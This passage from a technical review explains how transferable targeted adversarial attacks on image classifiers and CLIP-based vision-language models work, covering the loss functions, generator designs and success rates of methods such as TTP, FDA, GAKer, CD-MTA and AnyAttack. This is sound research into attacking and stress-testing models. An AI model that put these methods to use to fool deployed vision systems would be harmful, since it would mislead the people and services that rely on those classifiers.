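It clips this estimate, passes it to the surrogate, computes the cross-entropy of the target and adjusts the adapter before taking the next step. Chen and colleagues call this cascading training because each step starts from a point the adapter produced in the previous steps.

They also prove that, if the steps are small enough and the functions smooth, an update at one step doesn't raise the cross-entropy at the next. Neighbouring steps have nearly the same gradient, so a change that lowers the loss at one lowers it at the other. The proof doesn't establish that six steps are enough, but the experiments support the procedure. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, Dual-Flow averaged 70.8% on six victim models, while variants that added random noise in the first stage scored between 14.9% and 46.0%.

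None of these variants changes how the target is described, so they give no evidence that text is better than a label. Text is the natural choice for a model that already responds to it. CGNC has to learn from scratch how to turn an embedding into a perturbation, while Dual-Flow starts with a network that can already generate a picture of a sea lion from a text prompt. This may explain why 50,000 training steps of eight pictures each, or 400,000 pictures in total, were enough for Dual-Flow. CGNC was trained for ten passes through the whole ImageNet training set.

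Dual-Flow also gains much less from specialising in one class. Masked fine-tuning added 2.8 points with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and 2.4 with ResNet-152, compared with 17 and 10 for CGNC. The published average for the fine-tuned ResNet-152 version makes the gain look larger, but it includes the score on the surrogate. These results fit the suspicion that small generators perform worse when they must cover several targets at once. Dual-Flow is slower, however, because each picture needs twelve passes through a large diffusion network, while CGNC needs one pass through a small one.

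The perturbations look more like the target. Chen and colleagues stretched them to the full range of pixel values and had classifiers label them without the original photograph. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, six other networks classified an average of 72% of Dual-Flow's perturbations as the target class, compared with 14% of CGNC's.

Chen and colleagues take this as a reason why Dual-Flow transfers better, which would also support Liu and colleagues' claim about complete features. But CGNC's perturbations succeeded 53% of the time when added to photographs, nearly four times as often as they were recognised on their own. A perturbation evidently doesn't have to be a recognisable picture of the target to transfer, although it may help.

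### Why the targets still come from a list

CGNC, 2D-TGAF and Dual-Flow all draw their training targets from a fixed list of classes and minimise the surrogate's cross-entropy for the class drawn. A new class name at least gives the generator a meaningful input, unlike an untrained one-hot column, because CLIP has an embedding for "owl" even if the generator was never trained to target owls.

Training on other classes also changes how the generator responds to that embedding. Suppose the embedding is (0.8, 0.6) for "dog" and (0.6, 0.8) for "owl", and one first-layer output is a weighted sum of the two numbers. A training step with "dog" as the target, a gradient of 0.5 at that output and a step size of 0.1 changes the weights by (−0.04, −0.03). This lowers the output by 0.05 for "dog" and by 0.048 for "owl". With one-hot labels, the output for "owl" would not have changed.

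An update that improves the generator's output for "dog" also moves its output for "owl" in nearly the same direction, because the two embeddings are similar. Nothing in the loss trains the generator to use the remaining difference between them to produce an owl. With eight training targets, the generator only has to respond correctly to eight points in a 512-dimensional space. More targets would constrain it more tightly, so a network trained on 200 classes has a better chance of responding sensibly to a new one.

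A saved latent for "owl" would give 2D-TGAF more information, including the bird's outline, but the layers that turn latents into perturbations were not trained on owls either. Dual-Flow has an advantage because Stable Diffusion can already draw an owl. However, the attack must also make a classifier predict "owl" after each pixel value is clipped to within 16 of the original, and the adapter was trained to do that only for the classes on its list.

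## What is a feature-space attack?

C-GSP, CGNC and 2D-TGAF describe the target to the generator in different ways, but all three train on the same number, the cross-entropy of the target class at the surrogate's last layer. A feature-space attack has a different loss, which compares the altered picture's features with features that represent the target. In general, the attacker looks for a picture x′ that minimises

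D(f_l(x′), T), with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

where f_l(x′) stands for the surrogate's features at layer l, T for whatever represents the target, and D for a measure of difference. T can be the features of one photograph, a few statistics of those features, or a model fitted to the features of a whole class. The early feature-space attacks had no generator and optimised each picture separately.

### Matching one guide picture

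In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (2016), Sabour, Cao and colleagues took a source picture x and a guide picture g, and altered the source until its features resembled the guide's. They minimised the squared Euclidean distance

‖f_l(x′) − f_l(g)‖₂²

which adds up the squared differences over all the features. No pixel value could change by more than 10, and the loss didn't include any class label.

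On Caffenet, an early ImageNet classifier, Sabour and colleagues matched the 4,096 features of the last layer before the class scores. The distance to the guide's features fell to 12% of its starting value on average. In a test of 100 random pairs, Caffenet assigned 95% of the altered pictures to the guide's class and none to the source's. The altered pictures were also close to real ones in feature space, and 71% had the same three nearest neighbours as their guide. An attack on the class scores also produces a wrong label, but they found that the resulting features were not close to those of any real picture.

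The attack transferred poorly to other networks, which misclassified 54% of the pictures on average, but usually not as the guide's class. An experiment with untrained networks suggests why. When Sabour and colleagues gave Caffenet random weights, they could still reduce the distance to 12% or 26% of its starting value, depending on how they drew the weights. An untrained network has learned nothing about dogs or cars, so an attacker can evidently match a guide's features without adding anything to the picture that another network would recognise.

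### The Activation Attack

Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, designed a similar attack for transfer. Their Activation Attack takes ten steps with momentum to minimise the Euclidean distance to the features of one target photograph. The attacker keeps a small library of photographs for each class and picks the one whose features are furthest from the source's. The attacker must also choose a layer. The best layer depended on the surrogate but not on the victim, so the attacker can find it by testing on any second model.

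With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, ResNet-50 as the victim and a budget of about 18, the Activation Attack made ResNet-50 predict the target class for 75.1% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 42.5% for the best attack on class scores. On ImageNet this advantage nearly disappeared, with rates of 2.6% and 2.3%. The Activation Attack still made ResNet-50 predict any wrong class for 80.6% of ImageNet images, compared with 47.8% for the class-score attack.

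Inkawhich and colleagues found that no layer of the ImageNet model separated the classes well, so moving an image's features towards those of one photograph of a plane may not make the network classify it as a plane. They suggested aiming for the centre of the features of many target photographs instead.

### Why one photograph is a fragile target

A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, so when an object moves across the picture, its features move too. Suppose one feature responds to a dog's ears, and the layer computes it at four positions from left to right:

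| Picture | Feature values | Euclidean distance to the target | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, dog on the right | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Dog on the left | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 5.7 | 1 | 3 |
| No dog | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

By Euclidean distance, the picture without a dog is closer to the target than the picture with a dog in the wrong place. An attack that minimises this distance therefore uses part of its small perturbation budget to put the ears in the right position, which has little effect on a classifier's output. A difference in pose causes the same problem. *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (Gao, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) points out that the Activation Attack makes this worse by choosing the target photograph furthest from the source. If the source shows a cat on the left, the furthest "dog" photograph will tend to show a dog on the right.

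Using more photographs helps only partly. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) describes a Euclidean attack that can aim at any list of feature values, including an average. For n target photographs with features t₁ to tₙ and average t̄,

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖f_l(x′) − tᵢ‖² = ‖f_l(x′) − t̄‖² + a constant

so moving towards all the photographs at once is the same as moving towards their average. This removes the peculiarities of any single photograph. But the average of the two dog pictures in the table is 2, 0, 0, 2, which describes two faint dogs at opposite edges. To make position irrelevant, the attacker has to average over positions as well as over photographs.

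### Matching statistics

Gao, Cheng and colleagues treat a layer's output as a set of vectors, one for each position, and ignore where each vector came from. Their simpler method, Global-wise Alignment, computes the mean and variance of each feature across all positions and minimises the differences between the altered picture's values and the target photograph's. By this measure, the two dogs in the table would match perfectly.

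Pair-wise Alignment uses the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical measure of how far apart two sets of samples are. If sᵢ are the vectors from the altered picture and tⱼ those from the target photograph, then

MMD² = avg k(sᵢ, sⱼ) + avg k(tᵢ, tⱼ) − 2 · avg k(sᵢ, tⱼ)

where avg is the average over all pairs of positions and k, the kernel, measures how similar two vectors are. The kernel determines what the attack matches:

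- With k = s·t, the formula reduces to the squared distance between the two mean vectors, so only the means count.
- With k = (s·t)², it compares the average product of every pair of features. This captures which features occur together, such as ears with fur and not with feathers.
- With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only if the two sets have the same distribution in every respect.

Gao, Cheng and colleagues tested these losses on 5,000 ImageNet pictures with random target classes, a budget of about 18 and 20 steps. From DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, the success rates were:

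| Loss | Targeted success |
|---|---|
| Euclidean distance (Activation Attack) | 1.8% |
| Class scores, with momentum | 2.4% |
| Gaussian kernel | 2.4% |
| Mean and variance | 4.2% |
| Linear kernel | 4.4% |
| Squared kernel | 6.1% |

Ignoring position helped, which supports the argument about dogs on the left and right. The Gaussian kernel, the strictest comparison, did worst of the four new losses, so matching one photograph's distribution more closely is not necessarily better. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, the class-score attack did slightly better than all of the feature losses, though every rate was below 1.2%.

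The choice of target class affected success much more than the choice of loss. With the squared kernel, the attack succeeded in 38.0% of cases when the target was the class ranked second for the clean picture, 11.2% when it was the class ranked 100th, and 1.7% when it was the class ranked last. Equally good attacks can therefore show very different success rates if they are tested on different targets.

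### Learning what a whole class looks like

Statistic alignment still takes its target from a single photograph. In *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020), Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues had instead fitted a model to the features of the whole class. Their Feature Distribution Attack (FDA) works as follows:

1. Pass the ImageNet training pictures through the frozen surrogate and stop at layer l.
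2. Train a small network with two hidden layers to estimate, from these features, the probability that a picture belongs to the target class t.
3. Alter the source picture to raise that probability, in ten steps with a budget of 16.

The loss in step 3, −ln p(t | f_l(x′)), is again a cross-entropy. In effect, FDA removes the surrogate's later layers, attaches a new yes-or-no classifier, and attacks the resulting network. The small classifier is trained on images of many dogs in many places and poses, so it can learn which differences don't affect whether an image shows a dog.

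A variant, FDA+fd, also rewards any change from the original features:

η · ‖f_l(x′) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

When adversarial examples made on DenseNet-121 were tested on ResNet-50 over all 1,000 classes, the class-score attack with momentum succeeded in 2.2% of cases, FDA in 18.1% and FDA+fd in 30.9%. The gain from FDA to FDA+fd is surprisingly large, given that the extra term's weight η is only one millionth. This is probably because the cross-entropy gradient almost vanishes once the small classifier is confident. The momentum rule rescales every gradient to the same total size, so even a tiny extra term can then determine the direction of the next step.

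FDA's 30.9% is about five times the best result for statistic alignment on the same pair of networks, also with random targets. The ratio is only a rough guide because the test pictures, budgets and numbers of steps differed, but it suggests that relying on one photograph does more harm than requiring features to match by position. However, FDA requires training a separate classifier for every combination of class and layer.

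The best layers were in the middle of the network, at the end of the third of four blocks in DenseNet-121 and in the third of four groups in ResNet-50. In the FDA paper, Inkawhich and colleagues argue that earlier layers have not yet formed the classes, while later layers process them in ways specific to one network. They found that agreement between the small classifiers' outputs and the surrogate's was low up to the best layer and rose sharply after it, which fits this explanation.

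The low agreement also has a drawback, because a picture can satisfy the small classifier without convincing the surrogate itself. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability* (2020), by Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, therefore adds more layers to the loss, and the ordinary cross-entropy at the output. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, averaged over 75,000 attacks, the success rates were:

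| Layers in the loss | Without output cross-entropy | With output cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| One | 19.4% | 40.3% |
| Five | 38.6% | 57.9% |

Class scores contributed about as much as four extra layers of features, and the best attack used both. This is evidence against the view that class scores are simply the wrong thing to attack.

The class-score attacks in these papers were also weak baselines, because they stopped after 10 or 20 steps. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) measured the Logit attack at several lengths. For one pair of networks, its success rate rose from 31.4% after 20 steps to 64.0% after 100 and 71.8% after 300. The feature-space attacks might have improved with more steps too, but their large leads over class-score attacks were measured only in short runs.

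### TTP, a generator trained by distribution matching

In *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (TTP), Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) train a separate generator to match each target class, so the target enters only through the loss, as 1,300 photographs of the class. The attacker needs these photographs only during training, and the loss uses no labels.

At each training step, the generator alters a batch of source pictures, and also copies of them that have been rotated, cropped, flipped or recoloured. TTP smooths each result slightly and clips it to the budget. The frozen surrogate then processes the altered pictures, the altered copies and a batch of target photographs. The main loss compares the softmax probabilities p of an altered picture with the probabilities q of a target photograph:

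KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p) = Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ) · ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Suppose a photograph of an owl gets the probabilities 0.90 for "owl", 0.08 for "cat" and 0.02 for "dog". If an altered picture gets 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08, its cross-entropy for "owl" is 0.11, the same as the photograph's. The loss above is 0.17, and it falls to zero only when the smaller probabilities match as well. The generator can therefore learn from this loss which other classes real owls slightly resemble, whereas minimizing cross-entropy only raises the probability of "owl".

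The layer TTP compares depends on the surrogate, although the method is usually described as matching features. With a surrogate trained on ImageNet's labels, TTP compares the 1,000 class scores after softmax, so its standard form, which produced its best-known results, is not a feature-space attack in the strict sense. It compares true features only with a surrogate such as MoCo, which learned from unlabelled pictures and has no class scores. That version transferred better than CD-AP and the generator of Poursaeed and colleagues, both of which need a surrogate with class scores.

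The name "distribution matching" also overstates what the main loss does. The loss compares each altered picture with one randomly drawn target photograph. The generator has no information about which photograph will be drawn, so the output that minimises the expected loss is the same for every source picture, a kind of average over the target photographs. This pulls the altered pictures towards the centre of the class but does not reproduce its spread.

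A further term, neighbourhood matching, addresses the spread. For each batch, TTP computes the cosine similarity between the surrogate's outputs for every altered picture and every altered copy. It does the same among the target photographs, turns each row of similarities into probabilities with a softmax, and penalises the difference between the two resulting tables of probabilities. If the target class is fire trucks, for example, the altered pictures should resemble each other about as much as photographs of fire trucks do.

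Naseer and colleagues tested ten target classes with a budget of 16 and almost 50,000 pictures per target. These are the success rates on WideResNet-50-2, a wider relative of ResNet-50:

| Surrogate | Poursaeed and colleagues' generator | CD-AP | TTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 7.78% | 8.35% | 32.63% |
| DenseNet-121 | 34.79% | 46.01% | 56.80% |
| ResNet-50 | 61.82% | 69.27% | 78.25% |

The paper's headline claim of a fourfold improvement over the best earlier generator comes from the first row. VGG-19 is a poor surrogate for this victim, so the earlier methods had very low rates. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, TTP led CD-AP by 9 points. That lead grew to 23 points with 100 target classes, so the advantage doesn't depend on the ten classes chosen.

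All three generators share one architecture, so comparing them gives unusually good evidence about the effect of the loss. In an ablation against a VGG-16 trained on stylised pictures, TTP's main loss alone achieved more than twice the success rate of either cross-entropy generator. Adding the altered copies produced another large gain, and neighbourhood matching increased the success rate further. Some of TTP's advantage therefore comes from data augmentation, which a cross-entropy generator could also use.

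TTP also did better than the multi-layer version of FDA. In transfer from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 on the same ten targets, FDA reached 48.3%, CD-AP 53.7% and TTP 69.6%. CD-AP beat FDA even though it uses only class scores, while FDA uses several layers of features. Training a generator on many images can evidently make up for a less informative loss.

### Pushing features away

Many feature-space attacks have no target. The simplest maximises only the extra term from FDA+fd, to move the altered picture's features as far as possible from the original's. Inkawhich and colleagues tested this in the FDA paper, along with attacks that lower the estimated probability of the true class. With a budget of 8, their best combination caused errors in 79% of cases on average, 27 percentage points more than the best class-score attack. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, pushing features away worked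 slightly better than any method that used a model of the true class.

An attack can move features away from a point without knowing where the other classes lie. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability With an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019) starts from an adversarial example made by an existing attack, measures how the features in a middle layer moved, and pushes them further in roughly the same direction. To choose where the features end up, an attack needs a target, which can be a photograph, a statistic or a class model.

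In FDA's experiments, perturbations made at an early layer caused many errors because later layers amplified them, but they seldom produced the target class. The perturbed image resembled the target at the attacked layer, but the resemblance faded in later layers. A high error rate is therefore weak evidence that a feature-space attack could also produce a chosen class.

### Two meanings of "latent"

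Papers on these attacks often call a classifier's features "latent". The TTP paper describes matching distributions in the surrogate's latent space. GAKer, the generator in *Any Target Can be Offense* (2024), takes in the features that a frozen classifier extracts from a target image, which the paper's subtitle calls "latent infection". Latent features in this sense describe what the attacker wants the altered image to resemble.

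The word can also refer to the compressed code of a generative model, like the Stable Diffusion latents that 2D-TGAF takes as input. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, search for perturbations in that space. They encode the source picture as a latent z, adjust z for 150 steps, and decode it back into pixels after each adjustment. The loss is

−CE(f(Dec(z)), y) + λ · avg max(|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| − ε, 0)

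where CE is the cross-entropy of the true class y, Dec is the decoder, x′ is the decoded picture and the average runs over all pixel values. The attack also resizes and crops the decoded picture at random before the surrogate classifies it. The decoder tends to turn small changes in z into smooth changes in the picture, which Shaar and colleagues expect to transfer better than fine noise.

The Latent Transfer Attack is an untargeted attack on class scores that searches in an unusual space. Its loss uses no target class or target image and compares no features. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it fooled eight other networks 88.7% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% for P2FA, a recent untargeted attack that works on features.

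The comparison isn't quite fair, because the Latent Transfer Attack only penalizes going over the budget and doesn't clip the final image. With λ = 10, exceeding a budget of 16 by 4 at every pixel value would add just 0.16 to the loss, which a modest rise in cross-entropy would outweigh.

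## How does a generator take the features of a target image as its target?

Like TTP, *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) uses its target only in the loss, but the target is a single photograph, called the threat image. The attacker downloads a public image encoder and trains a generator to alter pictures so that the encoder's features for them are close, in Euclidean distance, to its features for the threat image. The trained generator takes in only the source picture, so the attacker has to train again for each new threat image.

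A generator conditioned on target features computes G(x, x_t) from two inputs, a source image x and a target image x_t, which changes throughout training. To target a new class, the attacker supplies an image of it, and the class doesn't need to be on a list of labels.

### GAKer step by step

*Any Target Can be Offense* argues that a one-hot label has no visual content, so a generator can only memorise what each class looks like. GAKer gets its description of the target from the surrogate instead:

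1. Remove the surrogate's last layer, which computes the class scores, and freeze the rest. What remains is the feature extractor.
2. Pass the target photograph through the extractor. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, this gives a vector of 2,048 numbers.
3. Transform the vector with a small module of two fully connected layers.
4. Use another small module, with one fully connected layer, to give the result the length that each residual block of a U-Net requires.
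5. Pass the source picture through the U-Net. Every residual block combines the picture's features with the target's.
6. Clip the output, which is the altered picture itself as in CD-AP, to the perturbation budget.

GAKer takes its U-Net from ESMA. ESMA uses a fixed embedding for each class, but GAKer uses a vector that depends on the target photograph, so two photographs of owls give two different vectors.

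The vector still has no spatial layout, because ResNet-50 averages each feature over all positions just before its last layer. It can encode that a picture contains ears but not where they are. Liu and colleagues' objection to one-dimensional target codes therefore applies to GAKer too, although GAKer's code is much longer than CGNC's.

### The two-part cosine loss

GAKer's loss compares directions in feature space. If f is the extractor, the loss is

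D(f(x′), f(x_t)) + 0.5 · D(f(x′ − x), f(x_t))

where D is the cosine distance:

D(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The first term compares the features of the altered picture with those of the target photograph. The second term passes the perturbation alone through the extractor, as if it were a picture, and compares the resulting features with those of the target photograph.

Suppose the extractor computes only two features, one for round eyes and one for feathers. The source is a cat and the target is an owl:

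| Input to the extractor | Features | Cosine similarity to the owl | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target photograph | (3, 4) | 1 | 0 |
| Source picture | (4, 0) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Altered picture | (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Perturbation alone | (0, 2) | 0.8 | 0.2 |

For the altered picture, the dot product with the owl's features is 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24. Both vectors have length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The total loss is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.14.

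Cosine distance ignores the length of the feature vectors. If the perturbation's features were (0, 4), the distance would still be 0.2. This probably matters for the perturbation term, because a perturbation is a very faint picture and may produce weak features even when it has the right pattern. A Euclidean loss would penalise those features for being weak.

The perturbation term rewards perturbations that resemble the target on their own, without the source image. A weight of 0.5 worked best for this term among the five, from 0 to 1, tested in the supplement to *Any Target Can be Offense*. Chen and colleagues later measured something similar by running classifiers on Dual-Flow's perturbations alone.

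GAKer's loss uses no class labels, but GAKer still depends on them because its extractor was trained with labels to recognize all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Unlike a one-hot label, an owl photograph therefore produces an informative vector even if GAKer never had owls as a target.

GAKer changes both the input and the loss. *Any Target Can be Offense* says that cosine distance replaces cross-entropy so that the generator can handle unknown classes, but it reports no version that takes photographs as input and uses cross-entropy as the loss. Its comparisons with C-GSP and ESMA therefore can't show how much the photograph contributes. Using a picture as input doesn't guarantee success. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, AIM, a generator that injects the content of a target picture, averaged 23.2%, while TTP, which has no such input, averaged 29.9%.

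### Which photographs and classes GAKer learns from

GAKer trains on 200 target classes with 325 images each. To pick the classes, a greedy algorithm represents each one by the average features of its images, starts from a random class, and repeatedly adds the class that is least similar on average to those already chosen. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, choosing classes this way instead of at random raised the success rate against ResNet-152 on the training classes by 16.5 percentage points.

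That gain is hard to interpret because each generator was tested on the same target classes it was trained on, and classes that differ strongly from each other may be easier to target. GAKer also needs a fair number of training classes. With 10 or 50, it seldom succeeded in targeting a class it hadn't trained on, while increasing the number from 200 to 500 helped little.

*Any Target Can be Offense* found that the quality of the photographs also had a large effect. It compared the 325 photographs per class that were easiest for the classifier with the 325 hardest and a random 325. In another test, it varied the number of photographs per class from 1 to 1,300, and 325 gave the best result. The paper suggests that larger sets include more blurred or obstructed pictures. Because the test added photographs in order of quality, it doesn't separate the effect of their number from the effect of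 their quality.

The attacker also has to choose a photograph when using the generator. In the tests on classes outside the training list, it was drawn at random from ten photographs per class that were relatively easy to classify. The published success rates therefore apply to clear pictures of the target, and an attacker with only a poor picture should expect lower rates.

GAKer's saving in training time depends on how often the list of targets changes. In the supplement's example, ImageNet's classes arrive in five batches of 200. On one graphics card, C-GSP would need 370 hours because it retrains for every batch, ESMA would need 680, and TTP, which trains a network for each class, would need 13,100. GAKer trains once, in 132 hours. But C-GSP needs only 74 hours for a single batch, so GAKer saves time only if the list changes and the attacker accepts its lower success rate on classes it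 was not trained to target.

### CD-MTA and spatial injection

GAKer's extractor has an advantage that its name for the task, attacking "unknown" classes, tends to hide. Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025), in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, a paper since retitled *Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, point out that the extractor learned those classes when it was trained as a classifier. Their own generator, CD-MTA, doesn't pass the target photograph through a classifier when the attack runs. It works as follows:

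1. Pass the source picture and the target photograph through the same encoder, which has three convolutional layers and trains with the rest of the generator. Each image becomes 256 feature maps of 56 by 56 numbers.
2. Process the two sets of maps in parallel residual blocks, and inject the target's maps into the source's. Repeat this several times.
3. Decode the source's maps into a perturbation.
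4. Add the perturbation to the source picture, blur the sum slightly, and clip it to the budget.

On ImageNet, CD-MTA is not completely separated from the unknown classes, because the surrogate still supplies the training loss, and it too was trained on all 1,000 classes. But the surrogate affects CD-MTA only through what the generator learns from it, and it no longer helps process each new target photograph.

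The injection in step 2 uses SPADE normalisation, a technique from image synthesis. At every position it computes

new z = γ · (z − μ) / σ + β

where z stands for the source's features, and μ and σ are their mean and standard deviation at that position. Small convolutional layers compute the scale γ and the shift β from the target's maps. Both have a separate value for every feature at every position.

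Suppose the source has two features, with values 2 and 6 at one position. Their mean is 4 and their standard deviation is 2, so normalizing them gives −1 and 1. If the target photograph has an owl's head at that position, the layers might produce a scale of 0.5 for both features and shifts of 3 and 0, which would change the values to 2.5 and 0.5. At a position where the target photograph shows only sky, a scale of 1 and a shift of 0 would leave −1 and 1 unchanged.

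AdaIN, an older technique that Gonçalves and colleagues considered, applies one scale and one shift to each feature across the whole picture, so it can't treat the head and the sky differently. MAN's recalibration has the same limitation because it multiplies each feature map by a single number.

### Why layout makes a single photograph workable

CD-MTA's main loss is also a cosine distance:

L_feat = 1 − cos(f_l(x′), f_l(x_t))

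Here f_l stands for the surrogate's feature maps at a middle layer, which have 14 by 14 positions. The loss treats all features at all positions as one long vector, so it compares each position only with the same position in the other picture. This seems to bring back the Activation Attack's problem with the dog on the left and the dog on the right, whose feature values of 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 4 had a cosine similarity of zero.

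The problem is worse for a generator that doesn't receive the target's layout. Suppose it receives only the information that the target photograph contains a dog, and the dog is on the left in half of the photographs and on the right in the other half. Its best output is the average, 2, 0, 0, 2. Its similarity to either photograph is 0.71, so the loss stays at 0.29 however long the generator trains. If the generator also receives the layout, it can put the dog's features on the correct side and bring the loss close to zero.

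Gonçalves and colleagues argue that spatial alignment allows a fair comparison with one target photograph, whereas earlier attacks had to average over positions or train a classifier for each class. The argument works for generators, but it doesn't explain why CD-MTA should do better than the Activation Attack, which optimised each perturbation against a known photograph and so always had the layout. CD-MTA must still use part of its perturbation budget to put features such as ears in particular places. Training on many pairs of pictures may make up for this.

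It is also unclear how much the layout contributes. The first version of the paper tests different losses and layers but doesn't compare SPADE with AdaIN, or with a target description averaged over positions.

### The feature reconstruction loss

CD-MTA's other loss compares the two pictures with the generator's own encoder E in place of the surrogate:

L_fr = 1 − cos(E(x′), E(x_t))

The total loss is 10 · L_feat + L_fr. Gonçalves and colleagues took the idea from autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input. CD-MTA has two inputs, the source and target images, and one output, which is meant to look like the source to a person but have the target's features when a network processes it. The pixel budget keeps the output looking like the source.

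The gradient of L_fr adjusts the injection modules and the decoder but not the encoder. Without this restriction, the encoder failed to learn useful features of the target. Gonçalves and colleagues explain that computing L_fr means feeding altered pictures to the encoder, which needs to learn from clean ones.

They then trained CD-MTA with each loss alone and with both. The targets were 800 ImageNet classes that the generator had not trained on. Averaged over the eight victim models other than the surrogate, the success rates in the paper's first version were:

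| Surrogate | Reconstruction loss alone | Feature loss alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 0.1% | 17.3% | 19.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.2% | 25.8% | 27.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.2% | 28.3% | 28.6% |

The feature loss accounted for nearly all of the attack's success. Adding the reconstruction loss raised success by about 2 points with two of the surrogates and almost nothing with DenseNet-121. With ResNet-50, most of the gain came from two vision transformers, which process a picture as a set of patches and have a very different structure from the surrogate. Success rose from 4.1% to 8.9% on ViT and from 7.9% to 15.1% on DeiT. On the surrogates themselves, the reconstruction loss lowered success slightly or left it unchanged. Both results fit the claim that reconstruction makes the generator less dependent on the surrogate.

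The gain was occasionally much larger on other datasets. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, the reconstruction loss raised the success rate against one classifier of car models from 6.1% to 15.6%.

Reconstruction alone gives near-zero results because L_fr doesn't adjust the encoder. An encoder trained with no other loss keeps its random starting weights, so the generator learns to match the features of an untrained network. Sabour and colleagues had already shown that an attack can match such features without making the image resemble the target to any other network. The ablation therefore doesn't show what reconstruction could achieve with an encoder trained some other way.

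### Which layer to match

Gonçalves and colleagues also trained a separate CD-MTA generator on each block of ResNet-50, whose feature maps shrink from 56 by 56 positions in the first blocks to 28 by 28, 14 by 14 and finally 7 by 7. The blocks with 14 by 14 maps gave the best results on unseen ImageNet classes, and results differed little among those blocks. Shallower layers, the 7 by 7 maps and the 1,000 class scores all gave worse results.

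Like Inkawhich and colleagues before them, Gonçalves and colleagues think that shallow layers don't yet distinguish the classes. They add that the deepest layers are too closely tied to the surrogate's training classes and dataset. The Feature Distribution Attack's best layer in ResNet-50 also had 14 by 14 maps. Because that attack used a different loss and no generator, the agreement is unlikely to come from a peculiarity of CD-MTA. The preference for 14 by 14 maps was also clear on datasets of birds, aircraft and cars, but 28 by 28 maps did about as well on datasets of very small pictures.

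All of these tests used targets outside the training classes. If deep layers are too closely tied to the training classes, that may not hurt an attack that targets one of those classes, so the best layer could be different for such targets.

GAKer matches features from the end of ResNet-50, after the 7 by 7 maps, so some of CD-MTA's advantage on unknown classes could come from its choice of layer. Applying GAKer's loss at a middle layer would help settle this.

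CD-MTA's separate encoder also makes it easy to train against several surrogates at once, by comparing features on each one. Training with VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 together raised success on unseen ImageNet classes by about 10 points on average. Gonçalves and colleagues consider this impractical for GAKer, whose input comes from its surrogate. But an attacker could presumably keep one extractor for the input and use the additional surrogates only in the loss.

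CD-MTA also trains faster than GAKer and CGNC. On the same graphics card and with the same number of picture pairs per pass, it took about 73 hours, compared with 205 for GAKer and 277 for CGNC, even though it made the most passes through the data.

### AnyAttack and training without labels

GAKer and CD-MTA both draw their training targets from 200 labelled classes. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *AnyAttack*, removed the classes altogether. Their generator attacks vision-language models, and every picture in a large unlabelled collection serves as a target during training:

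1. Pass a batch of pictures through CLIP's frozen image encoder, which turns each into an embedding of 512 numbers.
2. Decode each embedding into a perturbation with a budget of 16.
3. Add the perturbation to other, randomly chosen pictures from the batch.
4. Pass the altered pictures through CLIP, and train the decoder to make their embeddings match those from step 1.

The decoder receives only the target's embedding, so the perturbation for a given target image is the same for every source picture. Training adds it to five different pictures so that it can't depend on any one of them. An attacker can compute a perturbation once and reuse it, but using the same one for every source probably lowers the attack's success rate, as fixed patterns did in the tests by Poursaeed and colleagues.

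The loss in step 4 is contrastive, which means that it rewards a match with the right target and penalises matches with the wrong ones:

−(1/n) Σᵢ ln [ exp(zᵢ · z′ᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ · z′ⱼ / τ) ]

Here zᵢ is the embedding of target i, z′ᵢ is the embedding of the picture altered to resemble it, and n is the number of targets in the batch. This is the cross-entropy of a classifier whose classes are the pictures in the current batch.

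The temperature τ sets how strongly the loss penalizes close but incorrect matches, and it falls from 1 to 0.07 during early training. Suppose a target has a similarity of 0.6 to its own altered picture and 0.8 to one meant for another target. The loss for this target is 0.80 at τ = 1 and 2.91 at τ = 0.07, so at the lower temperature the decoder can reduce the loss much more by telling the two targets apart.

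Zhang and colleagues trained the decoder for 520,000 steps, with 1,800 pictures per step. The total, about 940 million pictures, is more than two passes through LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned pictures from the web. They then fine-tuned the decoder on smaller datasets, with two auxiliary models added to CLIP as surrogates. Both auxiliary models had been trained on ImageNet, so labels enter the complete attack indirectly.

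One evaluation measured retrieval, in which a model has to find the caption that belongs to a picture, or the reverse. The attack succeeds if the model pairs the altered picture with the target's caption. These are average retrieval rates for three larger CLIP models on MSCOCO, a dataset of captioned photographs:

| Victim | Best earlier attack | AnyAttack, CLIP as only surrogate | AnyAttack with auxiliary models |
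|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 20.9% | 26.2% | 35.9% |
| ViT-L/14 | 15.2% | 17.3% | 33.7% |
| ViT-L/14, larger pictures | 14.6% | 15.2% | 33.2% |

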